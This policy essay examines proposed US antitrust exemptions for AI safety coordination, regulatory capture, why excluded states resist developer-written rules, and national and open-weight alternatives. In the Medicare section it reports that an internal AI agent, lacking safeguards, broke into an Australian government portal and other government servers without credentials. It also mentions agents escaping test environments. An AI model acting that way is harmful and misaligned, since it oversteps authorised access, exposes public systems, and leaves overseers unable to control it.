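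The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows no more than an insubstantial part of the action to serve other ends. A market leader would find this hard to prove if a delay also protected its lead. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test or was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by letting a careless rival pull ahead.

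Some of the bill's omissions are surprising.

- The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval.
- A delay could last indefinitely, since the bill sets no time limit.
- The department would have to keep the notices secret, so a competitor or customer might never learn that a delay existed.
- The ban on price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets applies expressly to the exemption for sharing information. The bill doesn't repeat it for delays, where only the "exclusive purpose" test would stand in the way.

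Felstead's version would be safer for the public because of its transparency and time limits. An earlier House amendment by Bob Latta (House Rules Committee, 2026) would at least have sent the notice to the FTC as well.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action at the end of July. The bill's supporters also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill. Senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). But AI companies were still asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption in October.

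### The case against an exemption

The administration was hostile to that request, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said in September that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, and he does not oppose all cooperation, having voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024.

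Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose putting the companies' safety talks under a proper structure until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The accusation is plausible for a broad exemption, which would protect far more than safety work requires. It is weaker for threat reports, where the companies have little to gain from collusion. Talks alone cannot produce a binding pause, because the legal risk begins once the companies agree to one.

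Specialists in antitrust law mostly take a position in between. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred government regulation, believing the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber is a business lobby and published opinions from only a handful of experts, so their views may not represent the profession.

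### How European law differs

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of its treaty gives companies a defence that American courts are reluctant to accept. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this provision to let manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, partly because doing so would benefit the environment. A pause that made AI safer might also qualify.

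A standing exemption also covers joint research, on the theory that companies with complementary skills make faster progress together, as Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains. But it applies to competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which would probably rule out the three leading developers, and it generally doesn't cover agreements to limit output. The Commission's fines can be severe, such as the €875 million it imposed on Volkswagen and BMW in 2021 for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

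### Why companies might want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 each and brings three companies about $67 million each. No customer will lobby against the rule over $2, but each company has enough at stake to hire lobbyists. Stigler expected that industries with enough political power would use it to keep out newcomers.

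The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why such rules often sound virtuous. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold more when the shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers wanted.

The Schiff–Banks bill's endorsers include Google and two technology trade groups, as well as safety organisations such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Encode's co-director, Sunny Gandhi, argued that once companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

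But these safety organisations want more than the companies do. In September, four of them joined consumer groups in signing a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. If Congress passes the exemption and ignores the letter, the companies will have gained more from the alliance than the safety organisations have.

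A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. For example, a developer that has $20 billion in annual sales and keeps a fifth of it as profit would lose $40 million in profit if a newcomer took 1% of those sales. If a new audit requirement cost the developer $20 million but kept the newcomer out, the developer would be $20 million better off.

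### What a threshold does to the cost

An audit costs about the same whether the company is large or small. A fixed cost of $20 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Whether the small company has to pay depends on the threshold at which the rule applies.

Compare the large incumbent with two companies that each earn $50 million. One is a newcomer with rich investors, which spends $1 billion on training its model. The other is a small developer that spends only $30 million on training but still manages to build a model with a dangerous skill. The rule would cost them the following shares of their revenue:

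| The rule applies to | Incumbent | Rich newcomer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |
| Revenue above $500 million | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Training costs above $100 million | 0.1% | 40% | 0% |
| Models with the dangerous skill | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |

The revenue threshold burdens competitors least, but it leaves two dangerous models unchecked. The capability threshold covers all three models and puts the heaviest burden on the small developer, whose audit costs two-thirds as much as its training. The 40% figure overstates the burden on the newcomer, because $20 million is only 2% of its training budget and would hardly deter its investors.

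Falling costs make it harder to choose between a threshold based on training cost and one based on capability. If training a model with the dangerous skill costs $1 billion at first and the cost halves every year, it drops below $100 million in the fourth year. From then on, a $100 million cost threshold would exempt anyone who built such a model at the going price. A capability threshold would still apply, but to ever smaller companies.

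The industry could replace this fixed cost with a levy of 0.1% of revenue to fund common tests. The incumbent would still pay $20 million, and the small developer would pay $50,000 for the same scrutiny. An incumbent that supports strict tests but opposes such a levy probably values the barrier to competitors as well as the safety.

### Is it capture?

Defenders of safety rules can point out that many proposals exempt small companies. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which would be surprising if safety rules benefited incumbents. The governor vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

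The companies' opposition is only modest evidence against regulatory capture, because a developer may dislike rules that a legislature writes and still welcome rules that it writes itself. Under the planned Standards Authority, developers would write the rules.

A pacing agreement is harder to explain as capture when it binds only the leaders. If the best outside model is four months behind, the leaders lose about a third of their lead in a six-week pause. But if the agreement also stops outsiders from catching up, for example because cloud companies refuse to rent them chips, it keeps the leaders ahead. Antitrust law is toughest on a pause, even though it may set the leaders back badly, and more lenient toward common tests, whose fixed costs fall hardest on newcomers.

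A rule can benefit the people who write it and still be right. When the chemical company DuPont came to support phasing out the gases that destroy the ozone layer, it expected to sell the substitutes, but the phase-out still helped protect it.

Some evidence of whom a rule protects is available before it takes effect. A rule that protects the public should address failures that have happened or that tests have shown to be likely, such as agents breaking out of their test environments. If a cheaper rule would prevent the same failures, the people who chose the more expensive one should be able to explain why. It also matters whether competitors and independent experts can outvote the founders on what the tests contain.

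After a joint safety rule takes effect, researchers could track serious incidents and the number of new companies entering the market. If incidents fall and newcomers still pass the tests, the rule is probably protecting the public. If fewer companies enter and incidents don't fall, that would suggest regulatory capture. Outside auditors would have to confirm the incident counts.

Congress could also test Ferguson's suspicion by amending the Schiff–Banks bill so that every delay expires after six months and the notices become public once security details are removed. Developers that want time for safety work would lose little from either change, so the suspicion would look much stronger if developers fought both.

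## Why would excluded states refuse the rules?

Even if Congress added a time limit and public notices to the Schiff–Banks bill, Australia and Pakistan would still have no vote on what American developers agree to. That alone seldom makes a government refuse to cooperate, because governments accept many foreign rules they did not write. But two events in June 2026, a week apart, gave excluded governments more specific grievances. Washington cut foreigners off from two American models, and an American AI agent broke into an Australian government portal.

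### Harm without a say: the Medicare case

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

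OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or credentials.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post drawing on Guardian reporting, also reports that the agent reached four government systems. According to the same post, acting prime minister Richard Marles said Sam Altman had not mentioned the intrusion when the two met in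 September.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Australian officials account for nine days of the delay and OpenAI for about twelve weeks. The known damage was small, but a foreign company decided on its own when the Australian government would learn of a break-in on a government server. The planned Standards Authority would set standards for reporting incidents, so three American companies could decide how long the next affected government has to wait to be told.

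Australia responded by seeking stricter rules of its own. It set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case gave the government another argument for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. A state with this grievance may well accept a demanding safety agreement if it has some control over what the developers must tell it.

### Models that Washington can switch off

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive requiring it to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic published these terms the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

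Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the directive didn't require it to cut off Americans, because customers all over the world shared one cloud service and the company could not easily sort them by nationality. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the directive was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

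The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, or a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which the company argued other public models could find too. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns.

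The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

Customers abroad therefore lost access to both models for nearly three weeks, and their governments had no part in the decision. Even close allies got no exception. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the restriction still applied to its British staff because they were foreign nationals.

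The practical damage was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days of its launch. The precedent worries foreign governments more. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, concluded that Washington could end European access to advanced AI "at a stroke", and wanted Europe to have a say in how AI is governed.

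Foreign users also had some protection in June that they may not have next time. Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, so the government could not cut them off without also angering American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to determine users' nationality. Once developers can determine it, a ban on foreigners will harm them and Washington much less.

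### Lost income and the fear of staying behind

The Democratic Republic of the Congo exports cobalt, and its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked that trade to AI infrastructure in a UN speech in September. The country's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as Reuters reported in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The Congolese have long worried that a country that sells raw minerals and buys back finished technology leaves most of the profit to others.

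Safety rules could hurt excluded states in two ways. A pause delays useful products for everyone, and a costly test or a limit on computing power could stop their companies from catching up.

Estimates of how much a delay would hurt poor countries vary widely. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade. If that gain arrives evenly, a six-month delay would leave output about 0.2% lower. The World Bank has said that AI could bring a century's worth of development within a decade. At that rate, poor countries would lose five years' worth of ordinary progress from the same delay.

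Both institutions attach conditions, such as better electricity supplies, internet connections and skills. Where these are missing, people lose less from a pause at the frontier because they can't yet make full use of existing models. A temporary pause therefore gives a poor country only a weak reason to refuse the rules, while lasting limits on who may build advanced AI would give it a much stronger one.

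### Military insecurity

Pakistan has a more immediate worry about India. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council about the two countries' recent fighting. Autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles able to carry nuclear warheads were reportedly used for the first time between nuclear-armed states, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN guided AI to ensure global stability*. In November 2026 Pakistan warned that current wars were becoming "proving grounds" for AI that helps choose targets, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

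If one army's computers can pick targets in seconds, the other side has less time to check whether an attack is real. It will want equally fast systems, even if it would prefer that neither side had them. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not bind the Indian army, so Pakistan could accept the agreement's limits and still face the weapons it fears. If Pakistan relied on a foreign supplier for AI, the supplier might also cut off its access during a war.

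Secrecy about dangerous discoveries creates a related problem. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

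There is a good safety argument for keeping an encryption flaw secret until engineers fix it, because publishing it earlier would help criminals everywhere. But the NSA also spies on foreign governments, which rely on encryption to keep their messages private. A ministry in Brasília can't tell whether the secrecy is protecting it in the meantime or giving the NSA time to read its messages.

### Distrust and status

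Some governments may agree with a rule but distrust the people who wrote it. James Görgen, who writes about the absence of developing countries from these talks, argues for distrust in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). Days after telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI left it off the incident list it published with its own reporting protocol. OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an outside laboratory, Transluce, noticed this before OpenAI did. Under the White House Accord, auditors report to a committee of each company's board, and no public authority has to see their findings.

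OpenAI itself found the intrusion in the Medicare case and reported it, so Görgen's accusation that the companies conceal their incidents is too strong there. But even a government that doesn't suspect a cover-up may want someone other than the company's directors to read the audits.

The American government's position gives other states a further reason for suspicion, because their officials could easily conclude that Washington takes the danger of AI seriously only when it wants to restrict them. In June the government cited national security when it barred foreigners from two models. In September President Trump dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax", and the United States rejected international AI controls at the Security Council, where China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

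A state that cares about its status may reject a text that it would have signed if it had helped to draft it. Status is harder to separate from the other motives, because governments rarely admit that they care about rank. Barbados is a fairly clear case because it has no arms race with a neighbour and no prospect of building a frontier model. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, still insisted on "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The demand also predates the Medicare case and the US directive. Months earlier, in January, the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that was also speaking for China, welcomed a UN forum on AI governance.

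### What governments said at the United Nations

Five delegations raised AI at the UN four years ago. In September 2026, 128 did, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments. This selection can't show how common each view is, but it shows that the objectors disagree with one another.

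Pakistan wants frontier AI to slow down, but only under certain conditions. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that people must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He took the calls for pacing seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, the gap between them would widen and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion", in the words of Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Dar argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, the decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

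Some governments accept that AI needs rules but object to a small group writing them. Dar wanted UN forums open to every country. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reported that Pakistan was also joining a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation as a founding member. President Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to help shape the rules.

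Nigeria was much less worried about the technology. Speaking for President Bola Tinubu, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, schools and farms. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that use AI agents. He objected partly on the principle that regulation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create.

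India falls between the two sides. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its own goals. That position is compatible with safety rules, as long as India writes the ones that apply to Indian models.

These differences affect how the objectors could be won over. A vote might satisfy Pakistan or Barbados, but Argentina would probably use it to weaken the rules. Evidence of danger might persuade Nigeria, but it would only strengthen Pakistan's argument that a handful of companies should not be in charge.

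### Weighing the choice

A government deciding whether to comply can set two benefits against two costs. Let A be the value of the access to leading models that it gets by complying, and S the value to itself of the extra safety that its own compliance creates. Let R be the cost of restraint, such as later products and fewer chances for local companies. Finally, let p be the chance that a foreign government cuts off its access, and L the loss if that happens. The state complies if

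A + S > R + pL

Suppose that A is 3, S is 1, R is 2 and L is 15. These numbers are only illustrations, but it is reasonable for L to be much larger than A. A country that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around a service loses more when the service vanishes than it gained each year from using it. With a 20% chance of a cut-off, the sum is

3 + 1 − 2 − (0.20 × 15) = −1

and the state refuses. With a 5% chance, it is

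3 + 1 − 2 − (0.05 × 15) = +1.25

and the state complies. The break-even point is (3 + 1 − 2) / 15, or about 13%. A single cut-off in 2026 is too little evidence to tell a government which side of 13% it is on, so two sensible governments could reach opposite decisions.

Pride can also change the result. At a 5% risk, a government that counts the humiliation of obeying other people's rules as a loss of more than 1.25 will refuse, even though it would otherwise be better off complying.

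A good substitute, such as an open-weight model that runs on the country's own computers, makes a cut-off less harmful but also makes foreign access less valuable. If the loss from a cut-off falls from 15 to 5, the sum at a 20% risk rises from −1 to +1, and the state gains by complying. But if A also falls from 3 to 1, the sum returns to −1.

The formula assumes that a state that refuses gets nothing from the foreign models and has nothing to lose if they vanish. In practice it may ignore the safety rules and go on using the models. It then keeps A whatever it decides, and it faces some chance of a cut-off either way. If that chance is p when it complies and p′ when it refuses, complying is better when

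S − R + (p′ − p)L > 0

If complying leaves the risk at 20% and refusing raises it to 40%, the sum is 1 − 2 + (0.20 × 15) = +2, so the state complies. If the risk is 20% either way, the sum is −1 and the state refuses. A threat to withdraw access therefore works only if complying reduces the risk of losing it. The June 2026 directive applied to every foreign national, however their government had behaved, so it made foreigners afraid of dependence but gave their governments no reason to cooperate.

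### Free-riding

The formula includes only a state's own contribution to safety, because the state benefits from everyone else's contributions whether or not it complies. Bangladesh will benefit if American developers make their agents safer, even if it never enforces an AI rule. Economists call this free-riding: enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it.

*On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), by the economist Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors, analyzes how free-riding affects a cartel. When a cartel cuts its output to raise the price, companies outside it also get the higher price without cutting their own output, so an outsider can earn more than a member. The cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). The paper proves that, with a finite number of companies, a stable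 cartel always exists, although it may be small.

Scott Barrett applied the same two tests to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A simple example shows the difficulty. Take ten identical states. Each unit of restraint by any state gives all ten a benefit of 1, and q units of restraint cost the state that undertakes them q²/2. A state acting alone chooses one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. A member of a group considers the benefit to the whole group, so in a group of three each member chooses three units. The net benefits are:

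| Members of the group | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| All 10 | 50 | – |

Everybody would be best off in a group of ten, but that group would fall apart. Even a group of four would, because a member gets 14 by staying and would get 15.5 by leaving the other three. A group of three just holds, because a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves.

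Barrett found that larger groups could be stable under other assumptions about costs and benefits. But with many countries, a large treaty was stable mainly when cooperation added little to what they would have done separately. If this applies to AI, treaties that almost every state signs will tend to require little.

Barrett's model fits AI imperfectly. It adds up everyone's restraint, as one might add up reductions in pollution, but one careless developer of a dangerous AI system might cancel out the caution of all the others. Total restraint could therefore matter less than the restraint of the least careful developer. Most excluded states also have no frontier training to slow down. They would free-ride in other ways, such as by failing to inspect data centres on their territory or by letting a developer move there to avoid the rules.

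### What outsiders gain from rules they did not write

Free-riding may also make refusal less common than the speeches imply. In the table, a group of three raises each member's benefit by 2 and each outsider's by 6. Outsiders therefore have strong reason to stay out of the group but also to hope that it survives.

The same is true of many real states. Barbados could never have made Anthropic delay a training run. If three American companies slow down together, Barbados faces a lower risk of disaster and gives up no research of its own. It loses only by waiting longer for better products. If that loss makes R in the formula 0.5 instead of 2, the sum at a 20% risk of a cut-off is 3 + 1 − 0.5 − 3 = +0.5, so Barbados is better off complying even though the supplier is unreliable.

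Australia would have gained from an agreement that kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environments, no matter who wrote it. Many governments openly want such restraint. When Finland and Norway launched a call in September for common standards and testing before release, 22 leaders backed it.

A government that welcomes a safety agreement may still do nothing to help it, and this matters more for some countries than for others. The developers need very little from Barbados but would need far more from India, which has a large technology industry and intends to build its own models. India would therefore also give up more by accepting the developers' limits.

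## How can excluded states and citizens resist, and could they break the arrangement?

Besides complaining at the United Nations, a government that objects to the developers' rules can try to depend less on the developers or put pressure on them. Independence is expensive, and pressure works only for the few governments that control something the developers need, such as a large market or the machines that make chips.

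### Building a national model

South Korea is a good test of what a rich country can achieve alone. It has strong technology companies and a government willing to spend. Park reported in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026) that fears of losing access to foreign models had sped up its plans to build its own model by July.

Since 2025 the Korean government has run a competition among the country's developers. Its original goal was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Officials have since acknowledged that the field has changed, particularly after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April.

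In October South Korea announced a second, much larger project, due to begin in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) puts the government's share at 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion, which participating companies must match. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, so even if it succeeds, Korea could remain some months behind the frontier.

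Most of the public money, 3.9 trillion won, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If each does the work of ten H100s, which is a generous assumption, together they equal 100,000 H100s. OpenAI had 17 times that capacity at the end of 2025, and matching it would cost about 66 trillion won at the price Korea expects to pay. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) puts the country's other spending on AI, chips and data centres in 2027 at 21.3 trillion won, about a third of that cost.

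A developer with a modest budget can still produce a respectable model. Lee noted in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) that a model from Motif Technologies, a Korean startup, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index in August. It ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The best closed model had scored 60 in June. The Korean government nevertheless dropped Motif from its competition because judges found the model less useful in practice than its rivals.

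India has less to spend. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing and national models. Payments under Anthropic's deal with xAI could reach that sum in about four weeks. By February 2026 the agency in charge had received only 3.9% of the money, according to the website veda.ng, which cites an answer in parliament.

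The mission relies on private companies to supply the chips. India's Press Information Bureau counts more than 38,000 of them, which approved users can rent for 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. About two-thirds of the chips in the first round of bidding were H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

| | South Korea's new project | India's mission | OpenAI |
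|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $3.5 billion, matched by companies | Just over $1 billion | $50 billion on computing in 2026 |
| Chips | 10,000 Vera Rubins planned | Over 38,000, many of them H100s | 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Computing power compared with OpenAI's | About 6% | About 2%, if all were H100s | 100% |

The comparison flatters both countries, because OpenAI has kept expanding since the end of 2025.

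India also has too few customers for the chips it has. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad. The government is still adding 10,000 chips and has promised to buy five years of computing time on them.

In July the government told parliament that it had chosen 20 proposals for national models, as ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Two of the best known models come from the startup Sarvam AI, yet in November Sarvam announced a service that runs other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy more than the company. They cite an analysis in which 16 grants to model builders accounted for 83% of the committed computing subsidies,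 while researchers and students got 0.8%. They argue that India was paying for a few champions without the industry that would give them customers, suppliers and rivals.

Programmes of this size can't break a pacing agreement by developing AI faster than its members. Seventeen countries would each have to spend as much as South Korea, and pool their chips in one project, just to reach OpenAI's position at the end of 2025. British technology executives, whose companies might well receive some of the money, have asked their government for £20 billion, according to Woollacott's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (2026). That is roughly half of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026 alone.

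A sovereign model is more useful as a fallback. If Washington cut off foreigners again, a Korean hospital could switch to a Korean model that was worse but good enough for many tasks. A government with a fallback takes less risk by depending on the leaders, so it may become more willing to accept their safety rules. The fallback would still depend partly on the United States, since both countries' programmes rely heavily on American chips. But Washington would find it harder to disable chips already running in Seoul than to close an account with an American cloud service.

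### Downloading somebody else's model

Open-weight models are much cheaper to adopt. They are free to download, and the user pays only for the chips that run them and the people who maintain them. Almost any government can afford this for at least some of its work.

Open models appeal to excluded states mainly because no foreign government can withdraw a model from a ministry's own computers. That permanence is a problem for a safety agreement, because the maker can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards.

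Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to keep a dangerous hacking skill from the public for 12 months while engineers repair the software it could attack. If an open-weight model acquires the skill after seven months, about as long as such models have recently lagged behind the leading ones, the engineers lose the last five months. During that time, criminals can download a model with the skill, while the three companies' customers still can't buy one. The agreement was worth making if the most important repairs took less than seven months, but its members have little reason to keep it once the open-weight model has the skill.

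A limit on training would last longer. If the leaders stopped improving their models, developers who depend on distillation would soon have nothing better to copy. Only a developer able to improve its models without copying could use the pause to take the lead.

Governments that pay for open models can reduce the danger by attaching conditions to the funding. They could require outside tests before a developer publishes the weights, and refuse to fund the release of a model that fails. This would slow them down somewhat, but it would give them a safety rule of their own.

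### China's double position

Chinese developers are the most likely to advance on their own. China is outside the American group and is also the main alternative supplier for everyone else outside it.

China's official position suits both roles. The foreign ministry says China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI and gives equal weight to development and security, according to Zhang (2026), *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Chinese experts quoted there stress the right to development and promise more open-source AI. This appeals to a government that feels shut out of an American standards body. It is also convenient for China, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council but no vote in the Standards Authority.

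China can offer other countries AI models, but it has few chips to spare, since Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Indonesia's government, for example, can therefore credibly threaten to replace Claude with a Chinese model, but it would probably still run that model on American hardware.

Chinese suppliers could prove unreliable too, because a company that publishes its models' weights can stop doing so. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of its strongest model when Artificial Analysis ranked the model in October. Beijing could also forbid such releases if it came to see them as a danger to itself. Customers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

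A long American slowdown would give Chinese developers time to catch up and a chance to win foreign customers. That makes China the only outsider that could break a pacing agreement on its own. It couldn't do so quickly, because it had about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A six-week pause is too short for Chinese developers to close a gap of several months, but a year might be long enough, especially if they added smuggled or rented chips to their own.

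China would face the same risks as everyone else from an AI that escaped human control. Chinese authorities issued a third version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The framework gives American negotiators something specific to ask about, though it doesn't prove that Chinese developers would slow down too.

### Withholding machines, chips and memory

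A few excluded states could in principle stop the American developers from growing. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need.

Some of these measures would work faster than others. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and the shortage might take years to reach the developers. Refusing to maintain the existing machines would affect developers sooner. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, new data centres would stand empty within months.

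Taiwan and the Netherlands would badly hurt themselves by cutting off supplies of chips or chipmaking machines. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, and chips are its most important export. The Netherlands is an American ally, and ASML's chipmaking machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold in return. Neither government is likely to take these risks over the wording of a safety standard.

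A smaller demand would be more believable. The three governments could jointly ask that every buyer of advanced AI chips admit embedded evaluators. This condition would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and any newcomer that bought the same chips, so accepting it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. It would help a safety agreement more than an embargo would.

### Refusing to let inspectors in

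Any country that hosts a data centre can refuse inspections, without any special technology. If a pacing agreement relies on counting computing power, inspectors must be able to account for the large clusters of chips that a cheating developer might rent abroad.

India's surplus capacity shows how much such a refusal could matter. Its suppliers may soon rent chips to customers anywhere in the world. If Delhi kept foreign inspectors out, a developer could train a model there in secret. All the mission's chips are only about 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so training a frontier model there in a reasonable time would be very hard. But the chips would be more than enough for smaller secret experiments, or for copying a stronger model by distillation.

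A government that refuses inspections loses little at first, but it may lose investment later if developers or their insurers avoid data centres that nobody can inspect. Refusing also weakens the agreement without giving the government any influence over its terms. India would do better to allow inspections in exchange for a role in writing the rules, because the developers need its consent and have something to offer in return.

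### Europe's power over its market

The European Union has the strongest legal leverage. Its 27 members host no frontier developer, but the developers want to sell to their 450 million people. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, so it binds Meta and Chinese developers as well as the three companies planning the Standards Authority.

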